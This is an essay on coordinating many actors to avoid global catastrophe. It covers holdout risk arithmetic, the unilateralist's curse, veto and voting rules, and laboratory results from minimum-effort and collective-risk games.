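Delaying a catastrophe is valuable if something will end the danger, such as a vaccine against the pathogen. With two holdouts and a vaccine ten years away, the risk is 18.2 per cent. If researchers can finish the vaccine in five years instead, the risk falls to 9.6 per cent, the same as if one of the two holdouts complied for the full ten years. If a holdout can't be persuaded, funding the vaccine may be a reasonable substitute.

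Sotos suggests that planners compare the time a defence needs with the time until the risk reaches 1 per cent, rather than 50 per cent. If 10,000 people are capable of an attack and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of attacking per year, the risk reaches 1 per cent in about ten years. He thinks this is alarmingly short given how slowly drugs for infectious diseases appear. The defence also has to reach people, and the world has to detect the attack and decide to respond before the disease takes hold.

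A plan may instead delay the start of the danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models the years to 2100 as two periods, a safer one and then a "time of perils" in which people can engineer worse diseases. Avoiding catastrophe means getting through every year of both periods without one. If the perils end on a fixed date, each year of delay replaces a dangerous year with a safer one, but if they last 50 years whenever they start, delay only postpones the dangerous years.

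Waiting can also add risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines whether total risk over time is lower if artificial superintelligence arrives sooner or later. As an invented example, suppose a technology would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if someone introduced it today, and each year of safety research cuts the remaining probability by a tenth. Other dangers carry a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, which the technology would end if it worked safely. Without any delay, the total risk is 20 per cent. A delay of 14 years reduces it to 11 per cent, about the lowest it can go, but after a delay of 30 years it is back up to nearly 15 per cent. The best delay would be zero if research made no progress, and as long as possible if the technology did nothing about other dangers.

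Other dangers also affect how much a successful plan is worth. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, although people usually cite them in its favour. Getting through this century's danger achieves much more if the danger is temporary and risk stays low afterwards than if the next century's danger is likely to be fatal anyway.

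### How many holdouts can a plan afford?

The formula also runs backwards. If R is the highest acceptable risk over T years, and each non-complier has a yearly hazard h, then the largest number of non-compliers, m, follows from requiring that 1 − (1 − h)ᵐᵀ be no more than R:

m ≤ ln(1 − R) / (T × ln(1 − h))

For a 10 per cent risk over ten years, with h at 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.05, so one of the twenty actors can stay outside the plan. For a 1 per cent risk, it is 0.1, so none can. The table shows how many of the twenty can refuse for other values.

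| Acceptable risk | Over 1 year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | all 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 20% | all 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two people can agree on every fact about a plan and still disagree about whether it needs everyone to comply, if one would accept a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and the other wouldn't accept 1 per cent.

There is little precedent for what risk of global catastrophe is acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* recounts an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. He reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. According to the paper, that number probably could not have come from a meaningful calculation, but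 it does indicate the risk that Compton thought tolerable in wartime. To keep their combined risk over ten years below three in a million, twenty actors would each need a yearly hazard of at most about one in 67 million.

At that standard, the compliers matter as well as the holdouts, because laboratories that follow every rule still have accidents. If all twenty actors comply, but each retains a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing the catastrophe by mistake, the risk over ten years is 18 per cent, the same as with two outright holdouts and eighteen perfect compliers. Once everyone participates, a plan may therefore reduce risk more through better safety measures than through further diplomacy.

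### Actors who differ, or who affect each other

Real actors aren't equally dangerous. If each actor i has a chance pᵢ of defecting, the risk is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ) terms. Suppose one of the twenty actors has a yearly hazard of 10 per cent and each of the others has 0.5 per cent. If only the dangerous one refuses to comply, compliance is 95 per cent and the ten-year risk is 65 per cent. If only two of the others refuse, compliance is lower, at 90 per cent, but the ten-year risk is under 10 per cent.

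Cautious actors are presumably the easiest to recruit. If so, the holdouts will be more dangerous than average, and a calculation that assigns them the average hazard will understate the risk. Sotos mentions the extreme case of someone who acquires the means to end civilization in order to use it, and whose chance of defecting is therefore 100 per cent.

Sotos concludes that letting the hazard vary around an average makes survival less likely. That is true if the hazard differs between actors, but uncertainty about something they all share makes survival more likely. Suppose nobody knows whether a dangerous technique works. If it does, each of the twenty actors has a yearly hazard of 2 per cent, and if it doesn't, nobody can use it. At even odds the average hazard is still 1 per cent, but the risk over ten years is only 49 per cent because there may be no danger. If each actor's hazard were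 known to be 1 per cent, the risk would be 86.6 per cent.

In a threshold problem, shared causes can instead raise the risk. In the earlier example, a catastrophe requires 20 of 100 actors to defect, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If they defect independently, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.2 per cent. But there might be a 10 per cent chance of a political crisis, with each actor having a 55 per cent chance of defecting in a crisis and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. Each actor's average chance of defecting is still 10 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe is now about 10 per cent, because 20 defectors are almost certain in a crisis and very unlikely otherwise. Planners who rely on a margin therefore need to consider what could make many actors defect at once.

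People may defect because others have. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) modelled riots by giving each person a threshold, the proportion of the crowd that must already be rioting before they join. People with a threshold of zero, whom he calls instigators, riot even if nobody else does. In a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the instigator starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and the rest follow one by one until everyone is rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would riot alone.

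The two crowds are nearly identical on average, so a survey of how willing people are to defect would hardly distinguish them. Yet if 20 rioters were enough for a catastrophe, one crowd would cause it and the other wouldn't come close. The outcome also depends on which person a plan recruits. Restraining the person with a threshold of 1 leaves one rioter, while restraining the person with a threshold of 50 leaves 50. When the danger is that defection will spread by imitation, restraining the people quickest to imitate an early defector reduces the risk far out of proportion to their number.

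### Well-meaning defectors

Actors can defect without malice or self-interest. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider actors who all want what is best for everyone, but who each judge for themselves whether an initiative would be good and can carry it out alone. A harmful initiative will go ahead if even one of them mistakenly judges it to be good, and this becomes more likely as the number of actors grows. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse.

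In 1859, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. His rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the paper's model, the initiative has a true value V, and each actor's estimate is V plus a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose that V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An actor mistakes the initiative for a good one if his error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 per cent. If the initiative needs a majority, at least three of the five have to make the mistake, and the chance falls to 3 per cent.

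Critics describe the synthesis of horsepox as a modern case of this. A team at the University of Alberta assembled the virus from scratch and published the work in 2018. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, objected that although horsepox doesn't infect people, the paper made smallpox easier to synthesize, and that the benefits didn't justify this. In their reply, *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accepted that any method for assembling horsepox could also produce smallpox. They argued that this made the work relevant, because it showed that locking up the remaining smallpox samples no longer secures the virus. Whoever is right, other researchers could not have prevented the publication by declining to do the experiment themselves.

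People seem to fall for the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and AI researchers. Participants who could impose a risky event on everyone often did so when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this reluctance reduced the excessive risk-taking when only a few people could act and participants knew the stakes were high.

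### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

One option is to share evidence and arguments before anybody acts. This is often slow, and people may still disagree at the end. It can also defeat its own purpose, because telling everybody about a dangerous discovery to ask whether to publish it already makes it public.

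Actors can also correct their own estimates. The winner of an auction is usually whoever overestimated the prize the most, so a careful bidder offers less than his estimate. Likewise, an actor should ask what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In the paper's example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should go ahead only if his estimate is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

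If nobody else has published a discovery, that suggests they think it's dangerous, so a rational scientist stays silent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the same problem, shows that if every scientist reasons this way, their silence reveals nothing about what they think, and each can go back to trusting his own judgment. The stable solution is to publish only some of the time, even when the discovery looks beneficial. If 15 scientists each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time and regard the two possible mistakes as equally bad, anyone with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent. A harmful discovery is then published 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if they all follow their impressions. A majority vote brings this below 2 per cent, which is a strong argument for talking to each other if it's safe.

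The remaining remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for each person to go along with the group's decision, even while disagreeing with it. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, since his errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. More realistic versions are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if a majority would probably approve. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

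Holding a vote requires deciding who can take part. Limiting it to actors who can carry out the initiative excludes the people it would affect, as well as anyone who never acquired the means because they thought it was a bad idea. But an actor who intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote.

### Should one actor be able to block everyone?

Requiring a majority to agree before anyone acts gives more protection against harmful initiatives than letting any one actor go ahead, and requiring unanimity gives more still. But unanimity also lets one actor block a good initiative by mistaking it for a bad one, and the same arithmetic applies if each of five actors has a 16 per cent chance of making that mistake.

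| Who must agree | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of five | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as a reverse form of the unilateralist's curse, in which one actor can block what the others want to do. Their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

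The right rule depends on how bad each mistake is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) treats this as a screening problem in which accepting a bad proposal and rejecting a good one can do different amounts of harm. If good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring four votes instead of three is worthwhile once a wrong acceptance is about five times as bad as a wrong rejection. Requiring five instead of four takes a ratio of about 150. Giving every member a veto would be absurd for most decisions, but it is easy to defend when a wrong acceptance could kill billions of people and a wrong rejection would set research back some years.

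All of this assumes that the voters make independent mistakes. Five people who trained together and read the same papers may all miss the same danger, and then a vote adds little. Software can have the same problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a test of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

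Requiring unanimity can also change how people vote. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, found that groups did better under majority rule with a separate right of veto than under a plain unanimity rule. With a separate veto, a member who has mild doubts can vote no without automatically blocking the proposal. However, *A rationale for unanimity in committees* argues that when members personally gain or lose by how they vote, unanimity can make them more honest with each other, because everyone shares responsibility for the result.

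A broader objection is that the world needs more people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists Stanislav Petrov, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman among those who did good without the consent of their societies, and argues that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already hold such people back more than enough. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the similar case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured the leak. They concede that the curse may have done more good than harm in periods when people were too deferential.

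The curse assumes that everyone shares the same goal, so some of these examples, such as slaveholders' opposition to Tubman, aren't really cases of it. But excessive caution can do harm even among people who share a goal. In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralize. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that this severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about the antitoxins.

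Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, suggests a sensible limit to the principle. Society can already catch many individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who wrongly believes in a new malaria drug should usually continue, because later trials are meant to find the side effects. He would reserve the extra caution for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where no later check is likely to catch the error.

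Even in those fields, whether a veto makes people safer depends on what it blocks. If five governments must all approve the release of a modified organism and one mistakenly vetoes it, the organism stays unreleased. If all five must instead ratify a ban on releasing it, and each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the ban, the ban fails 58 per cent of the time and anyone may release the organism.

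## Does needing everyone make people give up?

The calculations so far have treated each actor's chance of defecting as fixed, but that chance may depend on the plan. Complying usually requires some sacrifice, and if one defector is enough to cause the catastrophe, an actor who doubts the others may decide there's no point in making it. Economists have measured how much this doubt matters by paying people to play a simple game.

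### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) first tested the minimum-effort game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Effort costs money, and the reward depends on the lowest level that anyone in the group picks. In dollars, each player earns:

payoff = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

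Each player earns $1.30 a round if everyone picks 7, and 70 cents if everyone picks 1. Someone who picks 7 while another player picks 1 earns only 10 cents. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) traces the game back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of a stag hunt, which succeeds only if every hunter does his part, although any of them could catch a rabbit alone.

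Suppose everyone chooses effort level 5. A player who moves up to 6 pays 10 cents more and doesn't change the lowest effort. A player who moves down to 4 saves 10 cents but loses 20 because the lowest effort falls. The same arithmetic applies at every level, so everyone choosing the same level is a Nash equilibrium at any of the seven levels, meaning that no player can do better by changing only his own choice. Everybody prefers the equilibrium at 7, and once the group is there, nobody can gain by leaving the work to others.

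The difficulty is strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other players will do, even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs. Suppose a player is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects the others to pick one of those levels. Picking 1 earns 70 cents for certain. Picking 7 earns $1.30 if all the others pick 7 and 10 cents if any of them doesn't, so it earns more on average only if the chance that they all pick 7 is above 50 per cent. In a pair, he needs to be 50 per cent confident in one partner, but in a group of 15 he needs to be a little over 95 per cent confident in each of the other 14. If he is only 90 per cent confident in each, the chance that they all pick 7 is 23 per cent, and picking 7 earns him 37 cents on average.

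A player can also doubt the others because he thinks they doubt each other. Crawford points out that even if 7 is obviously the best level for the group, each player also has to believe that it is obvious to all the others, and that they believe the same about everyone else.

### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck and colleagues recruited undergraduates at Texas A&M University to play in groups of 14 to 16, and announced each group's lowest effort after every round. Choices in the first round varied widely. After the third round, the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups, and most of the other players soon lowered theirs too. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1.

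The experimenters then made effort free, so picking 7 could never lose a player money. 84 per cent of the students picked 7 immediately, and 96 per cent had done so by the fifth round. They evidently understood the game and wanted the best outcome. But when the experimenters brought back the original cost, 84 per cent were picking 1 within five rounds.

Some of these students went on to play in pairs, with the same payoffs. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached level 7. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, choices drifted without a clear trend. Crawford thinks players in fixed pairs chose partly to influence what their partner would do next, while players whose partners kept changing mostly tried to predict each other.

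Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several experiments with this kind of game. The table shows how groups of each size did in the fifth round.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
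| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

In Varian's model of weakest-link systems, adding actors with identical costs doesn't change reliability. These players had identical costs, yet adding one player to a pair was enough to make success unusual. Hirshleifer argued that people undersupply safety less under the weakest-link rule because slacking off hurts the slacker. It does, but that helps only if people expect everyone else to keep up their effort.

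Crawford explains the collapse with a simpler game, in which players pick an effort of 1 or 2 and each earns twice the group's lowest effort, minus his own. If everyone picks 2, they earn 2 each. If one player drops to 1, he earns 1 and the others earn nothing. He earns less than before but more than anyone else, so if people copy whoever earns the most, they copy him.

### When the middle player counts

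In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) replaced the lowest effort with the median, the middle one when the efforts are in order. The main groups had nine players, so up to four of them could pick 1 while the median stayed at 7. The usual payoff was:

payoff = 0.60 + 0.10 × (median effort) − 0.05 × (median effort − own effort)²

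As before, a player earns $1.30 if everyone is at 7 and 70 cents if everyone is at 1, and everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium, whichever of the seven levels it is. But if one of nine players drops from 7 to 1, the median doesn't move, so the other eight still earn $1.30 each and he loses 50 cents. Under the minimum rule, the same drop would leave him with 70 cents and the others with 10 cents each.

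The groups no longer fell to the lowest level. With a few minor exceptions, they settled on their first-round median within five or ten rounds.

But that was often not the best level. A group that starts with a median of 4 and stays there earns $1.00 per player per round, 30 cents less than it could. A player who moves up to 7 alone cuts his own payoff to 55 cents and leaves the median at 4. Because no single player can move the median, one careless player can't lower it, but raising it takes five of the nine players moving together.

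Crawford describes the first median as a historical accident that determined what the group did later. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli questions this, because groups may differ in lasting ways, such as how much risk their members will take. In a group of cautious people, that caution would keep the median low in the first round and in every later one. A single push to a higher level might last if the first median was an accident, but would probably wear off if Al-Ubaydli is right.

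The median groups were also smaller than the minimum-effort groups, and the median game penalizes players more steeply for choosing a level far from the median. Group size probably doesn't explain the contrast, since minimum-effort groups of eight and nine also fell to level 1. The steeper penalty may partly explain why the median groups were stable.

Raab (2005), in *Can Endogenous Group Formation Prevent Coordination Failure?*, tested whether players could escape a mediocre equilibrium if they chose between two groups in every round. In theory, this should lead everyone to the top level under both the median and minimum rules, because players will leave a poor group for a better one. Under the median rule, the great majority of players did end up in a group with a median of 7. Under the minimum rule, the groups still fell to the worst outcome, because a single player who picked a low level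 could lower the result for whichever group he was in.

### Growing a group from a small core

Large companies and communities do coordinate, and Weber suspected this is partly because they start small. He tested the idea with groups of 12 students, using the same payoffs as the 1990 experiment minus 40 cents a round. In five groups that started at full size, the lowest effort fell to 1.

In nine other sessions, two students played together for the first five or six rounds while the other ten watched. Those ten then joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. When all 12 were playing, the lowest effort was still 7 in three of these sessions. It had fallen to 1 in another three, and was 3, 4 and 5 in the remaining three.

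Weber ran three more sessions in which the newcomers waited in another room and didn't know how the group had been playing. By the time the group had eight members, the lowest effort was 1 in all three sessions. At least six of the ten newcomers in each session picked less than 7 on their first turn, so one timid person wasn't to blame. Successful growth seems to depend on newcomers knowing the group's record and existing members knowing that they do.

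This evidence is encouraging but thin. If each session counts as one observation, a difference at least this large between the grown and ordinary groups would occur about 10 per cent of the time even if growth had no effect. Growth can also create bad expectations. In one failed session, players came to expect the lowest effort to drop by one whenever somebody joined, and lowered their own effort in advance.

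Weber also reports an experiment in which a participant acted as manager and decided when to add people. All four managers initially grew their groups too fast, and effort fell. Two of them started again, grew their groups more slowly, and reached 12 people, with the lowest effort at 6 in one group and 7 in the other.

A plan that needs everyone could likewise begin with a few actors who trust each other, and add others who have seen them comply. But the ten students watching Weber's first two players couldn't lower the pair's payoff, so effort was worthwhile from the first round. The founders of a real plan may lack that advantage. If 100 laboratories hold a dangerous pathogen, two careful ones can build up a record of compliance, but they take on the burden of complying and gain little safety while the other 98 can still release it.

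### More rounds, lower costs and talking

Playing more rounds might give a group time to recover from a bad start. In an experiment with groups of eight, Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998) found that one of six groups reached the best outcome over 10 rounds, three of six over 30 rounds and five of six over 90. But the longer games paid less per round, so the smaller stakes could have caused the improvement.

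Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, tested 78 groups of four in Copenhagen, varying the number of rounds and the stakes separately. Neither change made any difference. Three of 38 groups reached the best outcome over 10 rounds, and four of 40 did so over 50 rounds. Only two of those 40 groups rose to it from a lower level.

The two experiments differed most in how people reacted to a bad round. In Berninghaus and Ehrhart's longer games, the players with the lowest effort raised it in the next round more than 60 per cent of the time. In Gärtner and colleagues' 50-round games in Copenhagen, such players did so less than 20 per cent of the time. Part of the reason may be that Berninghaus and Ehrhart's system automatically repeated a player's last choice if time ran out, which may have kept some people at high effort who would otherwise have lowered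 it. Gärtner and colleagues had far more groups and would very probably have detected an effect as large as the original one, so extra rounds can't be a dependable remedy.

Lowering the cost of effort has raised effort more consistently. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) defines a player's payoff as the lowest effort in the group minus c times the player's own effort, where c is the cost of one unit of effort. Any common effort level is an equilibrium as long as c is below 1, so the equilibria alone give no reason to expect the exact cost to matter. But the cost does change which mistake loses more. In a pair, choosing one unit more than the other player loses c, while choosing one unit less loses 1 − c, so too little effort is the safer mistake when c is above one half.

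For n players, Goeree and Holt use a measure called the potential, which is the lowest effort minus c times the sum of everybody's efforts. When all players pick the same level e, this comes to:

potential = e × (1 − nc)

They predict that groups will tend towards the effort level with the greatest potential, which is the highest level if nc is below 1 and the lowest if nc is above 1. In the 1990 experiment, c was one half, so nc was about 7 in the large groups, where effort collapsed, and exactly 1 in the changing pairs, where choices drifted. When effort was free, nc was 0 and nearly everyone picked the highest effort, 7.

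Goeree and Holt tested the prediction on University of Virginia students, who played in changing pairs and could choose any effort from 110 to 170. The cost of effort, c, was one quarter in three sessions and three quarters in the other three. The average choice started near the middle of the range in all six sessions, but by the fifth round students were choosing clearly higher effort in the low-cost sessions than in the high-cost ones.

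By this rule, a group of 100 needs c to be below 1 per cent, so a plan that needs many actors looks very fragile. But the rule describes a tendency, and a group with a good history can overcome it. In Weber's groups of 12, nc was 6, above the rule's limit of 1, yet three of the nine groups that grew with informed newcomers were still at the top level when they reached full size.

Temporarily reducing the cost of effort may not be enough. The large groups in the 1990 study fell back to level 1 as soon as effort cost money again. But Brandts and Cooper found that temporarily raising the reward for high effort could move groups to a better outcome that lasted after the reward fell.

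Players in these games mostly couldn't talk, whereas governments and companies can. Blume and Ortmann (2005) let players send each other free, non-binding messages before choosing. This greatly improved coordination, although some groups still failed to sustain high effort. Weber cites other experiments in which large groups struggled even after communicating. Partly binding promises seem to improve coordination further.

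### When each player depends on only some of the others

In the ordinary minimum-effort game, each player's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the whole group. Recent research on networks examines what happens when it depends on the lowest effort among only some of the group. In a 2017 experiment at UNSW Sydney, groups of six played ten rounds in various arrangements. In one, player 1 depended only on himself, player 2 on player 1, player 3 on players 1 and 2, and so on up to player 6, who depended on all the others.

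Player 1 depends on nobody, so he should pick 7. Player 2 can work this out and should pick 7 too, and the same reasoning applies to each of the others in turn. Everyone picking 7 is therefore the only equilibrium, and the average effort in the last round was 6.72. For other groups, the experimenters changed one thing by making player 1 depend on player 6. This closed a loop, so that player 1 depended on someone who in turn depended on him. In these groups, the average effort in the last round was 2.08.

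The loop did less damage when there were fewer links. In groups of six where each player depended only on the one before, the average was 6.52 without a loop and 4.90 with one. The loop's length made little difference. Even larger groups did well without loops, and in two groups of 12 every player picked 7 in the last round.

Player 6 in the first arrangement usually made an effort, even though he needed everyone else to make one just as much as a player in the ordinary game does. Needing everyone is therefore not enough to make people give up. Giving up becomes a problem when actors need each other, because one actor's doubts then give the others a reason to doubt him.

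Some real safety systems have no loops of mutual dependence. A hospital depends on a vaccine factory to be careful, but not the other way around. Laboratories that hold the same deadly pathogen, however, all depend on each other to be careful, and reorganizing them can't change that. A country can partly break this loop by stockpiling a vaccine.

### From students to governments

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) list bank runs, the adoption of new technology and competition in research among the situations that economists model with a similar structure. People don't necessarily fail to coordinate in these situations as often as students do in the laboratory. Some economists think coordination failure is the exception, both in experiments and outside them.

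Large groups of students failed in these games even though their interests agreed and no player could gain by leaving level 7 while the others stayed there. Governments and companies lack this advantage, because they might profit from breaking a rule that everyone else keeps.

The players also had disadvantages: they usually couldn't exclude or punish the least careful player, and there were often more of them than there are states that could cause a given catastrophe. If only two governments can cause it and they expect to deal with each other for years, the fixed pairs are a better guide than the groups of 15. Who plays may also matter. In the Copenhagen experiment, the only trait that predicted how well a group finished was its average score on a test of whether people check their first intuition before answering.

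The stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with those in a real catastrophe. In a typical two-hour session in Texas, a student could earn between about $6 and $35. Gärtner and colleagues found that stakes five times larger made no difference, but even those were less than a dollar a round, so we can learn little from this about how people act when their survival is at risk.

Goeree and Holt's rule compares the cost of effort with its benefit, and safety measures can cost far less than a catastrophe. Suppose a disaster would cost each of 20 laboratories $100 million, and they could prevent it if all 20 spent $1 million each on safety measures. Then c is 0.01 and nc is 0.2, which favours high effort. This fits Hirshleifer's observation that people cooperate in disasters, when the danger is plain to everyone. But if the laboratories think the disaster has only a 10 per cent chance of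 happening without the measures, each expects to lose $10 million rather than $100 million. That raises nc to 2, so the rule predicts that they will give up, even though the measures would still be worth ten times their cost if everyone took them.

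## What if nobody knows how much effort is enough?

The plan to protect the lake was fairly simple because everyone knew that 40 laboratories had to stop dumping. Real thresholds are seldom so clear. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) gives several examples. With enough debris in low orbit, one collision could set off a cascade that makes the orbit unusable. If people use an antibiotic heavily enough, resistant bacteria thrive. A fish species dies out once fishing reduces it below some minimum population. Scientists can be confident that such limits exist without knowing exactly where they are.

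Barrett shows that not knowing the threshold can turn a coordination problem into a prisoners' dilemma. When actors know the threshold, and each would lose much more from crossing it than from doing its share, each wants to contribute as long as the others do. Without that knowledge, each usually does better by contributing little whatever the others do, even though they would all be better off if everyone contributed.

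### Six players and 120 euros

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether groups of six students would reach a known threshold. Each player started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

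Suppose five players give €20 each over the ten rounds. If the sixth does the same, he keeps €20 for certain. If he gives nothing, the fund stops at €100 and the €40 he still has is worth only €4 on average, so he should give the €20. But if nobody else gives anything, he can't reach €120 alone and should keep his money. Everyone giving €20 and everyone giving nothing are both Nash equilibria, and all six players prefer the first.

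Manfred Milinski told the news agency IPS that all the groups should have reached the target. IPS blamed free riders, who stopped paying in the hope that others would make up the difference. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most of the groups that failed missed by a small margin. A narrow miss is particularly bad because the players have already given up much of their money and will probably lose the rest.

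Barrett thinks the players almost certainly failed mainly because they couldn't communicate, let alone agree on a treaty. He imagines that all six sign a treaty to give €20 each, and that one then leaves. The other five can respond by cutting their total to €84. The leaver can add the missing €36 and keep €4, or add nothing and keep €4 on average. Barrett assumes the leaver would pay. The five members would then keep €23.20 each, and the leaver would keep €4 instead of the €20 he would have kept by staying. Such a treaty is called self-enforcing because, without any outside enforcer, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Threatening this cut would be risky in practice, because a leaver who expects €4 either way might refuse to pay out of spite, and everyone would then probably lose everything.

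Later evidence supports Barrett about communication. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran almost the same game in Australia, but let players propose a group target and pledge their own contributions before the first and sixth rounds. The proposals and pledges weren't binding, yet nine of ten groups avoided the loss. However, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that messages had no effect on genuine free riders, though they helped cooperative players to keep going when their group fell behind.

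### A target of 150 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player could give up to 20 poker chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Each chip given paid all ten players 5 cents. If the group gave too few chips, every player lost a further sum. Each player first proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding. Players then contributed in a single round, so nobody could make up for a shortfall afterwards.

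In one version of the game, players knew that the group needed 150 chips and that each of them would lose €15 if it fell short. In the other versions, either the loss, the number of chips needed, or both were unknown. A computerized wheel picked the unknown amounts after everyone had contributed, with every value in the range equally likely.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Average proposal | Average total given | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
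|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference, but all 20 groups that didn't know the threshold failed to prevent catastrophe. Sixteen of them gave so few chips that it was certain. The other four reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 per cent, but it still happened when the wheel was spun.

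The price of a chip, compared with what its buyer gets back, explains most of this. When the threshold is 150 and the other nine players give 135 chips between them, the tenth player saves €15 by giving 15 chips. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, and the chip also pays each of them 5 cents. A player who buys a €1 chip therefore gets back 20 cents, while the group gets back €2. The group does best by giving all 200 chips, but a player who cares only about his own money gives none.

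Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012) illustrates the same effect with an environmental threshold. If people know exactly where the threshold is, preventing a small step across it lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 100 percentage points. In its example where the location is uncertain, preventing the same step lowers that chance by only 4 points.

When players didn't know the threshold, more of them gave ten chips than gave none, which suggests that they were willing to buy the cheap chips for the group's sake. But they pledged slightly more on average than players who knew the threshold, and then gave about half as much. At least three-quarters of them gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2 per cent of players who knew the threshold.

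### Why a margin weakens the incentive to comply

Both groups that failed with a known threshold did so because one person gave far less than they had pledged. Those two people were 1 per cent of the 200 players. If each of ten players has a 1 per cent chance of defecting and the plan needs all ten, it fails 9.6 per cent of the time, close to the observed rate of 10 per cent (two groups in 20).

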